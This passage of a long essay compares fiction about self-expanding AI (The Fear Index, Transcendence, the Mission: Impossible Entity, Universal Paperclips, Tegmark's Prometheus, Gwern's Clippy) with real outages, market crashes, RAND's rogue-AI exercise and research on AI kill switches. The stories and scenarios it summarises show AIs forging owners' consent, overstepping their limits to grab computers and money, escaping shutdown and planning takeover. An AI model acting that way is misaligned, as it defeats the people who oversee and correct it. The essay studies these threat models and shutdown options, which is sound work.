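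Microsoft attributed the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's use by many companies that run critical services. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 of the roughly 110,000 flights scheduled that day, according to figures from the analytics company Cirium in DW's *CrowdStrike outage*. GAO's *CrowdStrike Chaos Highlights Key Cyber Vulnerabilities with Software Updates* (2024) reported that hospitals interrupted critical care and some financial institutions couldn't serve their customers. About 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage.

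The computers all failed from the same cause, not because one brought down another. The outage became a cascade only later, when a crashed computer stopped an airline from working and its passengers were stranded somewhere else.

### What the novels get right and wrong

Hertling's timing is believable when compared with real worms. Phage needs about 21 doublings to spread from 5,000 computers to, say, ten billion devices. That would take three minutes at Slammer's early speed and about 13 hours even at Code Red's, so Leon could be asleep for most of it. Fourmilab praised Hertling for grasping how fast everything can happen, which many similar novels miss.

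Both writers are also right about shared dependence. Suarez's Daemon is dangerous because thousands of companies rely on the same kinds of automated ordering and record-keeping. The CrowdStrike outage suggests that fewer computers would have been enough, provided they were the right ones. In that outage, a trusted supplier's update also reached 8.5 million machines without breaking into any of them. Sobol similarly hides a back door in games that people install willingly, which is more plausible than anything Phage does.

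The least plausible thing about Phage is that it runs on everything. Slammer could infect only machines running one vulnerable Microsoft database product, and the CrowdStrike file crashed only Windows computers. A car, a phone and a door lock may have different processors and operating systems, and Phage would need a separate way into each. Hertling partly addresses this by letting Phage copy algorithms from the systems it infects, but Phage has to get into a system before it can copy anything from it. Differences between countries would also limit the spread. China was largely unaffected by the CrowdStrike outage because it relies more on its own technology, according to MDWiki's *2024 CrowdStrike incident*, and Russia and Iran reported no disruption.

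The evolution of a mind within days is much less plausible. Phage would have plenty of generations, about 10,000 a day if each took 8.5 seconds. But selection would favour fast copying, and therefore small programs. Slammer spread so quickly because it fitted into one packet of 404 bytes, while Code Red needed about 4,000 bytes and the Nimda worm about 60,000. A version of Phage with the beginnings of a brain would have to send that brain to every new host, and simpler rivals would fill the machines first. Competition for already infected machines might reward better defences, but a program can be very good at deleting its rivals without understanding anything.

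Cooperation is difficult for a related reason. Copies that share a task have to exchange messages over the world's networks, nearly all of which Phage has filled with copies of itself. Slammer's copies were interfering with each other after three minutes, even though each only had to send a single packet.

Phage also needs electricity. If the power stations are among the utilities that stop working, most of its hosts will shut down once their batteries run out.

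## 2010 to 2026: the Flash Crash, The Fear Index and AI in markets

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American shares lost around $1 trillion of value within half an hour and recovered most of it within an hour, according to Tonkin's *Robert Harris* (2011). The computers and power stations kept working, whereas Phage stops payments by filling the computers that handle them. The thriller writer Robert Harris used the crash as the climax of *The Fear Index* (2011), in which a trading program acquires its own computers and makes a fortune as prices fall.

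### The crash of 6 May 2010

The standard account of the Flash Crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Traders were already nervous that day about European government debt, and buyers were getting scarce. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 pm.

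At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the first 75,000 contracts in a similar earlier sale, when people handled some of the trades, had taken the company more than five hours.

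The regulators' staff describe what followed:

1. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long, bought many of the first contracts. They built up a holding of about 3,300, which is near the most they usually keep.
2. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these. Trading volume rose, so the mutual fund's program sold faster, and the E-Mini fell about 3 per cent.
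3. Other traders bought the cheap E-Minis and sold shares in New York, which spread the fall to the stock market, as in 1987.
4. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts around among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The price fell another 1.7 per cent.
5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. When it resumed, prices steadied and then rose.

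Some individual shares kept falling after that. Many firms' trading programs had paused automatically because prices were moving so fast, and staff had to work out whether the data was wrong or some catastrophe had happened. Firms that had to quote a price at all times had left placeholder quotes far from any sensible value, so a few orders went through at a penny or $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The main indices finished the day about 3 per cent down.

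### A runaway loop with no intelligence in it

The 9 per cent rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but on 6 May much of the volume came from traders selling the same contracts back and forth to one another.

A simplified model shows how this can run away. Suppose other people's business accounts for B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times in all, counting the first sale. If V is the volume in one minute, the volume in the next is:

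B + 0.09 × m × V

The volume settles at B ÷ (1 − 0.09m) if m is below about 11. If m is higher, the volume keeps growing until the order runs out.

| Times each contract changes hands | Final volume, compared with B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 1.8 times |
| 8 | 3.6 times |
| 10 | 10 times |
| 12 | No limit |

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. If the loop had caused the whole increase, each contract would have changed hands almost ten times. The true figure was probably lower, because frightened people were also trading more.

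The selling program followed one rule, had no picture of the market and could not learn, and nothing else in the loop was intelligent either. Like the PARC and Cornell worms, the program got out of control because of a counting problem. It counted trades when it needed to count willing buyers. As at PARC, a stop signal built in advance ended the trouble.

### The argument over the cause

The regulators' staff attributed the Flash Crash mainly to the mutual fund's sale, but several people in the markets disagreed, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. The staff's figures support both sides.

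Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term investors sold more than 80,000 E-Minis and bought about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without it, purchases would have slightly exceeded sales, although some investors bought only because the price had dropped. But the program also sold its remaining 40,000 contracts after the five-second halt, at more than twice its earlier rate, while prices were rising fast, so its selling can't have been enough to push prices down by itself. It mattered because hardly anyone was buying at the time. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the CFTC, concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

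High-frequency traders got most of the public blame. In a survey that June, over 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. They tend to take the last few contracts on offer at the current price just before it moves, then post new offers at the next price. On a calm day this only speeds up small price changes, but when everyone is selling it makes the price fall faster, which costs slower traders money.

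In 2015, American prosecutors charged a new suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to make it look as if there were more sellers than there really were. He pleaded guilty the next year. His orders may have helped to frighten off buyers on the day of the crash, but he switched the program off a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall, so he is better seen as one contributor among several.

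### The Fear Index

Harris had wanted for years to write a novel like *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in which a private corporation, rather than the state, threatens freedom. He told Glor in *"The Fear Index," by Robert Harris* that he had only just started the book when the Flash Crash happened. He also had *Frankenstein* in mind, according to NPR Illinois' *Robert Harris, In 'Fear' Of A Financial Frankenstein* (2012), and set the story beside Lake Geneva, where Mary Shelley began her novel.

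Alexander Hoffmann is an American physicist who used to work at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. He built a learning program there that started to get into the laboratory's computers, and CERN dismissed him when he refused to restrain it. He now runs a $10 billion hedge fund with an English partner, Hugo Quarry, who handles the clients. The fund's program, VIXAL-4, counts fear-related words in the news and online, works out how they relate to prices, and trades on the result, because frightened people behave predictably. The program's name comes from the VIX, a measure of how much traders expect the S&P 500 to move, which journalists call the fear index.

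The novel covers about a day. Hoffmann receives a first edition of Darwin's book on the emotions, and the bookseller insists that Hoffmann ordered it himself. An intruder who has the alarm codes attacks him at home. Someone has bugged his house and office, apparently on his instructions, and is moving money through accounts in his name. Hoffmann can't remember doing any of this, and people around him begin to doubt his sanity.

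Meanwhile VIXAL is trading very profitably. While Hoffmann and Quarry demonstrate it to investors, it bets against Vista Airways by buying 12.5 million options to sell the airline's shares at €7.28 each. This puzzles everyone because the airline seems healthy. Then the television news reports that one of its planes has crashed in Moscow. It emerges much later that terrorists brought the plane down, and that VIXAL had found a warning on a jihadist website while the plane was still flying. Because its task is to trade on fear, VIXAL placed the bet without warning anyone.

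A hedge fund normally balances its bets so that some gain when others lose. VIXAL stops doing this and bets heavily on a general market fall. The chief risk officer, Ganapathi Rajamani, wants to override it, and the firm dismisses him. He later dies in the office lift shaft.

Hoffmann works out that VIXAL has been giving orders in his name. He traces it to an unstaffed warehouse full of computers near the airport, which he never agreed to rent. As the markets crash, he burns the place down, but VIXAL carries on trading. *The global financial crisis and its aftermath* (Arch, 2021) quotes a passage in which Quarry protests that he has just watched the hardware burn, and a colleague replies that there must be other hardware they don't know about. Quarry imagines VIXAL in an office block in Mumbai, or hidden on a hundred thousand home computers. It has made the fund an enormous profit, and he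 lets it continue. According to the firm's slogan, which appears near the end, the company of the future will have no workers or managers and will be alive.

Sky broadcast a four-part television version in 2022, with Josh Hartnett as Hoffmann.

### Would the scheme have worked?

VIXAL has a more practical way of getting computers than any program discussed so far. It has money and can pass for a rich man by email, so it rents a building and buys machines. Like ELOPe in *Avogadro Corp*, it expands by forging its owner's consent, but it earns its own money rather than depending on one company's budget as ELOPe does.

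Bichler and Nitzan (2014), in *The Capitalist Algorithm*, describe the program's built-in goal as beating the average, and argue that it sets off the crash to bring the average down. If a fund with $10 billion under management bets $5 billion on a fall and the market drops 9 per cent, the fund gains $450 million, or 4.5 per cent, and beats the market by 13.5 percentage points. If it held only cash, it would still beat the market by 9 points. A program with this goal gains from other people's losses even when it earns nothing itself, and nobody has to tell it to cause them.

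The amounts are realistic, since the order in the real crash was less than half the size of Hoffmann's fund. Collecting the profit would be harder. VIXAL has to buy back about $5 billion of E-Minis, or more than 90,000 contracts. That is more than all the long-term sellers sold in the 13 minutes before the low, so its purchases would probably have pushed prices up before it finished. If it had waited until the end of the day, when the market was down about 3 per cent, it would have made $150 million. VIXAL would do better to predict a crash that other people cause. The novel leaves some room for that reading, since Davis (2011) writes in *The perils of computer-driven trading* only that the system "appears to have prompted" the meltdown, and Harris's own note points out that the crash really happened.

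Real firms were already reading the news for signs of fear before Harris wrote about it, as he admitted in an interview, according to Commonweal's *Fear factor*. Harris did invent VIXAL's independence. A real fund's brokers and auditors would notice a large secret position, although they would have to do so within a day.

At the end of The Fear Index, VIXAL is in control and nobody is trying very hard to stop it, but little has collapsed. Prices recover, banks open the next morning, and VIXAL still needs a market to trade in. The book is about both self-expansion and a crash, but it connects them rather loosely.

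### What scholars have made of it

In *The Fear Index and Frankenstein Finance*, Langley admired the novel's account of hedge funds but objected that portraying finance as a monster that has escaped its maker leaves ordinary readers with nothing but despair. He wanted studies of how markets physically work, because they show that markets are fragile and that people could arrange them differently. The Flash Crash supports his argument. A company chose the 9 per cent rule, an exchange had installed the pause that ended the fall, and regulators later ordered similar pauses for individual shares.

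Bichler and Nitzan reject the idea that VIXAL is independent. They regard capitalism as a system of power in which every investor must try to outdo the rest, and VIXAL as a perfect servant of that system. This reading fits the plot, even for someone who doesn't accept the whole theory. VIXAL keeps the aims of a hedge fund throughout, with fewer scruples, much as Omohundro's robot has the aims of a chess player.

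Harris compares VIXAL to a shark, which nobody can judge morally. Crosthwaite (2013), in *Animality and Ideology in Contemporary Economic Discourse*, argues that economists and novelists have begun to picture economic man as an animal instead of a machine. He welcomes this as a challenge to the belief that markets are perfectly rational, but warns that it makes behaviour with a particular history look natural. The shark comparison makes hedge funds' behaviour look natural in this way, although they follow rules that people wrote and can change.

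*The Fear Index* has almost no human traders. In Tom Wolfe's *The Bonfire of the Vanities* (1987), young men in shirtsleeves shout at each other across a bond-trading room. Hoffmann's analysts all have doctorates in mathematics or physical science, talk in whispers and look after VIXAL, the program that does the trading. When VIXAL drops its hedges, hardly anyone is left whose job is to object, and the firm has just sacked the one person who did. Arch reads the novel as a story about risks that innovation creates and that past experience does little to help people measure.

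### Knight Capital and the false tweet

Two later accidents show how little sophistication a trading disaster requires.

Knight Capital carried out share orders for other brokers. On 1 August 2012 it put new software on its order-routing system but missed one of the servers, where an old, unused function started running again. The function was supposed to count the shares it had bought or sold and stop when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counting code in 2005, so it no longer stopped. While handling 212 small customer orders, the system made over 4 million trades in 154 shares in 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million.

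According to the SEC, Knight's system sent staff emails before the market opened that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight also had no check that compared the orders leaving the system with the orders entering it. A group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a rival, Getco (Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*).

Like the PARC worm, Knight's system kept running because it was no longer keeping count. But Knight itself bore most of the damage, because every bad trade lost it money and gave someone else a bargain. A program that trades badly soon runs out of money, so a financial version of Phage, which spreads regardless of its own position, would not last long.

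The other accident is closer to VIXAL's method. At 1:07 pm on 23 April 2013, hackers posted on the Associated Press's (AP) Twitter account that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell about 1 per cent, from 14,697 to 14,554 (MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013)). The S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion in three minutes, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The AP and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered almost at once.

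Programs that scan the news had apparently sold on the tweet, just as their owners intended. A program that counts alarming words can't reliably distinguish a false warning like this one from a true one like VIXAL's airline warning. The hackers needed only a stolen password to set off the fall, whereas the mutual fund in 2010 had sold $4.1 billion of futures. Programs also bought again as soon as the denial arrived, so their speed helped to end the fall as well as deepen it.

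### Trading programs that learn

VIXAL learns, unlike the software in these accidents, which followed fixed rules. Officials began to worry about learning programs soon after the crash. Tonkin quotes a suggestion from a 2011 working paper for Foresight, a British government science programme, that wild feedback loops become more likely as computers make more of the trading decisions. Dave Cliff, a computer scientist who wrote for the same project, expected computers to design future trading programs and thought people might find the results extremely hard to explain.

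Financial authorities have since given more specific warnings. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned that if many firms rely on the same few models and data sources, they may all trade the same way in a crisis. The International Monetary Fund thought that AI could make markets more efficient but also faster and more volatile under stress. The warning closest to Harris's novel came from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee in April 2025, which suggested that a model might learn that it makes more money in periods of market stress and then act to make them more likely. Bichler and Nitzan believe VIXAL does this, but the committee had no example of a real model that had done it.

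Experiments so far have had mixed results. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market with several programs that had some information about a share's true value and learned to trade by trial and error. Rivals with such information should trade heavily enough to compete away most of the profit. These programs learned to trade less heavily, which kept profits high for all of them, although they couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

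The programs came to collude in two ways. In calm markets, a program could infer from the price that another had traded too heavily, and it responded by trading heavily too, which made cheating unprofitable. In noisy markets, the programs learned badly. One that traded boldly and had bad luck dropped that strategy and never learned that it was usually profitable. Because all the programs made the same mistake, they ended up acting like a cartel. The matchboxes that inspired P-1 would have the same trouble with a game of chance, since they lose a bead after every defeat, even one caused by bad luck.

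In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board found that language models followed the crowd less than finance professionals had in the same trading experiment. Each trader gets a private hint about a share and can see what earlier traders did, and the models relied more on their own hints. They could still be led to herd when the instructions told them to maximise profit and copying others was the best way to do it.

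This result reduces the worry about panic, but the experiment gives every trader a different hint, so it doesn't test what happens when traders all receive the same one. If a thousand funds ask the same model about the same news story, they may all sell together without copying one another.

### The fall in AI shares in November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 5.5 per cent. The chip maker Nvidia lost more than $440 billion in market value, and the seven biggest technology companies together lost more than $1 trillion (Financial Express' *$1 trillion tech wipeout*). The whole market lost about as much for a few minutes in 2010. The 2026 losses remained when trading closed, so the fall wasn't a flash crash by the usual definition.

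The reported causes were human and fairly ordinary. According to *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), a Reuters story in The Korea Times, investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres, which many communities dislike. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put around 30 per cent of the American capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Investors also doubted the returns on AI spending, and higher interest rates had made it harder to raise money for smaller companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI. CoreWeave's shares fell 12 per cent, and the price of insuring its debt against default reached a record.

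In *The Fear Index*, a program called VIXAL acquires computers and then profits from a crash. In November 2026 prices fell partly because investors doubted that companies could build and pay for all the computers they had planned. Much of the world's new computing capacity depends on borrowed money and high share prices, so most AIs that want more of it have another reason to keep markets calm. VIXAL is an exception because it profits from the fall, and in a slump it could probably rent idle machines cheaply.

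## 2014 to 2025: films in which switching the machine off is the disaster

In three big-budget films released between 2014 and 2025, the software runs on so many of the networks people depend on that removing it brings the networks down too. The technician in Leinster's 1946 story refuses to shut down the tank for much the same reason, but in that story switching off one household machine solves the problem. In *The Fear Index*, Hoffmann burns VIXAL's warehouse, but the program carries on from other computers and nobody outside the fund suffers from the fire.

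### Transcendence

In *Transcendence* (2014), directed by Wally Pfister, the AI researcher Will Caster is dying because a member of the anti-technology group R.I.F.T. shot him with a polonium-laced bullet. His wife, Evelyn, copies his mind into an experimental quantum computer with help from their friend Max Waters. Will survives as software, as Debby Charteris planned to do in *True Names*, and asks for an internet connection so he can grow. Max doubts that the software is really Will and wants to switch the machine off.

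Will then grows like this:

1. R.I.F.T. tracks Evelyn down. She connects Will to the internet by satellite just before the group destroys the equipment.
2. He makes a fortune on the stock market. Evelyn spends it in Brightwood, a run-down desert town, on an underground data centre and a field of solar panels to power it.
3. Over two years he develops new medicine and nanoparticles (microscopic machines) that can repair bodies and materials. He heals sick and injured people, but afterwards he can connect to their minds and control them.
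4. The particles spread through wind and water, and his code reaches networked computers all over the world.

Will pays for his computers by trading, as VIXAL does, but unlike P-1 or Phage he also has his own electricity supply. He says at the end that he did everything for Evelyn, who wanted to repair the damage humans had done to nature. When the government decides to stop him, the particles have already begun to remove pollution and disease, and the economy shows no sign of failing.

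Max and R.I.F.T. write a virus to delete Will's source code, knowing it will also destroy technological civilisation. Evelyn agrees to carry it in her body so that Will takes it in when he uploads her mind, but he notices it immediately. The FBI and R.I.F.T. then shell the data centre. The attack fatally wounds Evelyn and leaves Will with enough power to heal her or upload the virus, but not both. R.I.F.T.'s leader threatens to kill Max, and Will uploads the virus, so the shutdown succeeds only because the machine cooperates.

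A worldwide blackout follows. Three years later, a shop in Berkeley uses a computer keyboard as a doorstop, and Max has heard that Boston has electricity and Denver has some telephone service. He finds that a few of Will's particles have survived in the Casters' garden, where a metal mesh shielded them.

The length of the blackout is hard to explain. A virus that deletes code leaves the hardware intact, and recovery from the CrowdStrike outage took days, not years. Recovery would take much longer if power stations, telephone networks and the factories that make spare parts all stopped at once, because each needs the others to restart. People might also be afraid to reconnect anything in case Will came back. Pfister doesn't say which of these happened.

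### The Entity

*Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) begins aboard a Russian submarine with a cyberweapon called the Entity, which was supposed to sabotage the submarine as a test. The Entity tricks the crew into sinking themselves with their own torpedo, then escapes into the world's networks. The film reportedly left President Biden more worried about AI.

Buckmaster writes in *Dead Reckoning Part One has a truly great modern villain* that the Entity, the film's AI, reaches from banks to military systems. It can erase a person from live surveillance footage, imitate a colleague's voice and rewrite old records. As a precaution, the American intelligence agencies have typists copy their files onto paper. Paper records exposed both the Mailman and ELOPe in other stories of this genre.

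The submarine's wreck holds the Entity's original source code, which can be reached with a two-part key. Whoever has the code can destroy the Entity or control it. Most governments want control, since the owner would have a weapon that works on every other country's computers and would decide what people believe. Each government also has reason to fear that a rival will get the code first. The agent Ethan Hunt doesn't trust anyone with that much power and wants to destroy the Entity.

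In *The Final Reckoning* (2025), Ethan Hunt learns that destroying the Entity would also destroy all of cyberspace (USM Free Press, 2025). President Sloane warns of a global economic collapse. Owning the Entity therefore looks less harmful than destroying it, at least to anyone who expects to stay in control.

The Entity is meanwhile taking over the world's nuclear arsenals, helped by human followers who expect the survivors to build a better world. It intends to start a nuclear war and survive it in a digital bunker in South Africa. This is an odd plan for a program that has spread almost everywhere, because the war would wreck most of its hardware and kill the people who maintain it. P-1 also wanted a well-defended home, but it didn't plan to destroy its other computers. The Entity's plan makes sense only if it considers people its main danger and the bunker can run without them.

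Hunt's team avoids the economic collapse by tricking the Entity into entering a removable drive instead of the bunker's computers. To do this, they combine malware called the Poison Pill with the module that holds the source code. A team member traps the Entity in the drive just before the missiles launch, and Hunt keeps the drive. Fangirlish (2025) noted that the film seems to play down the consequences Sloane warned about.

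The trick also undermines the warning. Software moves by copying, so the Entity would have to delete itself from every other computer as it entered the drive. It could have survived by leaving copies behind, as P-1 apparently did. And if the world's networks can keep working after the Entity leaves them, removing it never required destroying them.

### The argument behind the films

The dilemma in these films depends on four premises:

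1. **Dependence:** people need certain networks for food, money, electricity and medical care.
2. **Spread:** the AI is running throughout those networks.
3. **Inseparability:** nobody can remove the AI without shutting the networks down.
4. **Cost:** shutting them down for long enough would be a catastrophe.

If all four are true, removing the AI causes a catastrophe. Removing it may still be the right choice if leaving it alone would be worse.

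Dependence has the best support, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. But people can reduce their dependence in advance. A hospital that keeps paper charts or a waterworks with manual valves can keep running for a while without a network.

The AI's ability to spread is the weakest premise. Phage already had the problem that different devices need different ways in, and the Entity also has to get into systems with no outside connection. Modern Diplomacy's *How Possible is 'Mission-Impossible'* points out that nuclear command systems are often physically isolated, and that a launch needs separate verification and more than one person. The Stuxnet worm did get into an isolated Iranian nuclear facility, but it was a small program made for one target. The most capable AI models need specialised chips and a lot of memory, which a cash register or a door lock doesn't have. An AI could still control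 such devices from a data centre, but then shutting down the data centre would stop the AI without destroying the devices.

People can usually remove an AI from a single computer by wiping it and reinstalling clean software. It is harder to do this everywhere before the AI spreads back. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told AFP in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that if an AI spread a worm, people would have to stop all the copies simultaneously, device by device. If ten billion devices were infected and the clean-up missed one in a million, 10,000 copies would remain, twice as many as Phage had at the start.

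Papernot also described how AI could become inseparable from other systems without infecting them. As businesses and public services build AI into their work, cutting off its computing power will also stop legitimate functions, at what he called an "enormous" cost.

Engineers are trying to make narrower off switches. Salesforce sells one that can stop a single AI agent by blocking the credentials it needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licences would stop the AI without affecting ordinary computers. This would work less well if hospitals and power companies came to need those chips too, which is Papernot's point.

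### RAND's robot insurgency exercise

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has simulated a similar crisis with people who might have to manage one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president. Of the 50 participants in the report's table, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven who had been principals, the most senior group. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

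The exercise had two stages. In the first, participants learned that a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were similar attacks abroad, and nobody knew who was responsible. The participants had to advise the president on how to respond and prevent more attacks. In the second stage, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents were spreading through the world's digital systems and taking over factories, with no known motive.

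Participants' advice depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and try to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to lock down networks, and they couldn't easily seek that help while trying to deter China. Governments in the Mission: Impossible films have the same difficulty, as they compete to own the Entity when they need to cooperate against it.

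In every run, participants questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide-scale shutdown. They asked which systems were most at risk, whether they could switch off only those, and what damage their own emergency measures would do. Some suggested building physical off switches into machines, because an AI that controlled a machine might ignore a command sent over the network. In two runs, participants discussed the security and civil rights problems of putting such switches in so many products.

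Three capabilities came out as priorities:

- **Rapid analysis** of AI systems and cyberattacks, to find out who or what was responsible and how to counter it. Participants thought this might require help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts.
- **Resilient infrastructure**, including secure communications and backup systems for essential services.
- **A detailed response plan**, written before the crisis, for finding compromised systems and shutting them down.

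Many participants thought that by the second stage an effective response might be nearly impossible. Their view is weak evidence of how likely such a crisis is, because RAND had told them that the AI had already spread. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want. Participants looked for options between doing nothing and switching everything off, which the films mostly leave out, and found few ready. RAND hadn't yet tested whether the capabilities they asked for would help.

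### Would shutting down the internet work?

Michael Vermeer, who worked on the exercise, also assessed more drastic measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). The paper considers only extreme cases, in which an AI is spreading worldwide and threatens human survival or the continuity of government. Vermeer doubts that a global internet shutdown would be fully effective, because the internet has so many alternative routes and no single owner. A shutdown without preparation would cause massive economic harm and put essential services at risk. In Gwern Branwen's story about an escaped AI, a network lockdown causes a recession.

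Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the computers it already occupied, and organise this without the internet. Vermeer's conclusion is in one way bleaker than *Transcendence*. The film's blackout gets rid of nearly all of Will, but in reality people might suffer most of the damage such a blackout causes and still have the AI.

Vermeer was no more optimistic about the other measures he examined. Using nuclear explosions in space to disable electronics would have uncertain effects on the AI, do enormous damage to infrastructure and risk a nuclear war. People could also release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computers, but Vermeer considered this speculative and warned that they could lose control of those programs too. Releasing them would mean deliberately starting the kind of fight that brings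 down the networks in *True Names*.

A simple calculation shows why it matters so much whether a shutdown would work. Suppose an AI will cause a catastrophe with probability p, and a shutdown has probability q of preventing it. If the shutdown costs a fraction s of what the catastrophe would cost, it reduces the expected loss only when p × q is greater than s. If a shutdown costs a tenth as much as the catastrophe, the results are:

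| Chance that the shutdown works | Worth doing if the catastrophe is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% or less | Never worth doing |

In *The Final Reckoning*, nuclear war is almost certain within days, so even a very damaging shutdown could be justified if it had a good chance of working. The decision to release the virus in *Transcendence* is much harder to defend. The virus works, but it does about as much damage as many of the disasters it might prevent, and there is little evidence that Will intends to cause one.

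### Cutting the power to one data centre

By the same calculation, it is better to act early, while the AI is in a few known places and stopping it would cause little disruption. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, think that cutting the electricity would be most useful against this sort of target, a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. But they find that US federal and state officials have no quick, legal way to do it. If the company wouldn't act voluntarily, the government would probably have to go to court.

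Officials might also struggle to find where the AI was running. Cutting the grid connection might not stop it, because data centres have backup power. In two recent incidents, data centres kept running after losing their grid connection.

Politicians have been discussing kill switches anyway. In September 2026, California's governor set up a panel to consider them for advanced AI, while a federal bill to require them had stalled, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

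## 2017 to 2025: stories written by people who study AI

Since 2017, several people who study AI or follow the research closely have written stories in which hardly anybody sees a reason to press the kill switch until it is too late. These writers knew the arguments of Bostrom and Omohundro, so their machines have a clear reason to acquire more computers. The economic collapse is harder to justify, because a machine that plans ahead would usually avoid one.

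### Paperclips and cartoons

In *Universal Paperclips* (2017), a browser game by game studies professor Frank Lantz, you play the machine in Bostrom's paperclip example. You start by clicking a button to make one paperclip at a time, then sell the clips, buy machines that make more, and invest the profits in the stock market. Two million people played the game, according to *2017*, an essay in a series on the history of text games.

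The AI's growth is limited mainly by its processors, and it can get more only if people trust it. It earns their trust with favours. Curing male baldness is worth 20 units of trust, and world peace is worth 12. Once it has a monopoly and no longer needs people, it turns the Earth and then the rest of the universe into about 3 × 10<sup>55</sup> paperclips.

The game's code gives the AI increasing returns on processors. With p processors, its creative work runs at a speed of p<sup>1.1</sup> × log<sub>10</sub> p + p − 1. Ten processors give a speed of about 22 and a hundred give 416, so ten times the hardware does about 19 times the work. An agent like this has even less reason to stop growing than the paperclip maker whose output grows only in proportion to its computers.

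Schmalzer argues in *The Ontology of Incremental Games* that the game teaches the player to think like the machine. Lantz made the related point that players are intelligent people who become completely absorbed in a goal they know is arbitrary.

The AI in Tegmark's *The Last Invention of Man*, the opening tale of the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), makes its money through ordinary business. A secret team inside a technology company launches Prometheus, an AI that is best at designing other AIs, on a Friday morning. The team keeps it off the internet and sells its work:

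1. Prometheus writes small programs that do paid online chores, such as transcribing recordings. Each dollar spent on cloud computing brings in more than two, and the team's money doubles every eight hours. At that rate, $16,000 on Friday night becomes $1 million by Sunday night. The team settles for about $1 million a day to avoid attention.
2. It makes animated films and series, which bring in $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three.
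3. Renting so much cloud capacity might look odd, so shell companies build data centres around the world. The staff think they are running ordinary commercial ones.
4. Companies that the team secretly controls sell new inventions, buy up news channels and gradually take over the work of governments.

The stock market keeps falling because most of the team's companies are unlisted and listed companies can't compete with them. This hurts anyone with a pension fund, but most voters think their lives are improving. People decide how far Prometheus grows, so it isn't quite self-expanding AI. According to Impett in *Prometheus Wired*, Tegmark insists that Prometheus would eventually escape.

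### Clippy's first week

Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows machine-learning research closely, wrote *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) to describe a very fast takeover using only known kinds of neural network. The story links to dozens of real papers. Its headings are times, starting at one second.

One second into the story, a researcher at MoogleBook, a fictional technology company, starts a routine experiment because a reviewer wants error bars on his paper. The experiment evolves programs that learn to play games, use websites and write code. It is too small for MoogleBook to have to report it under an international agreement on large training runs. At one minute, the researcher goes out to bars in San Francisco. By one hour, the program, HQU, has learned that taking control of its surroundings is the general way to solve problems.

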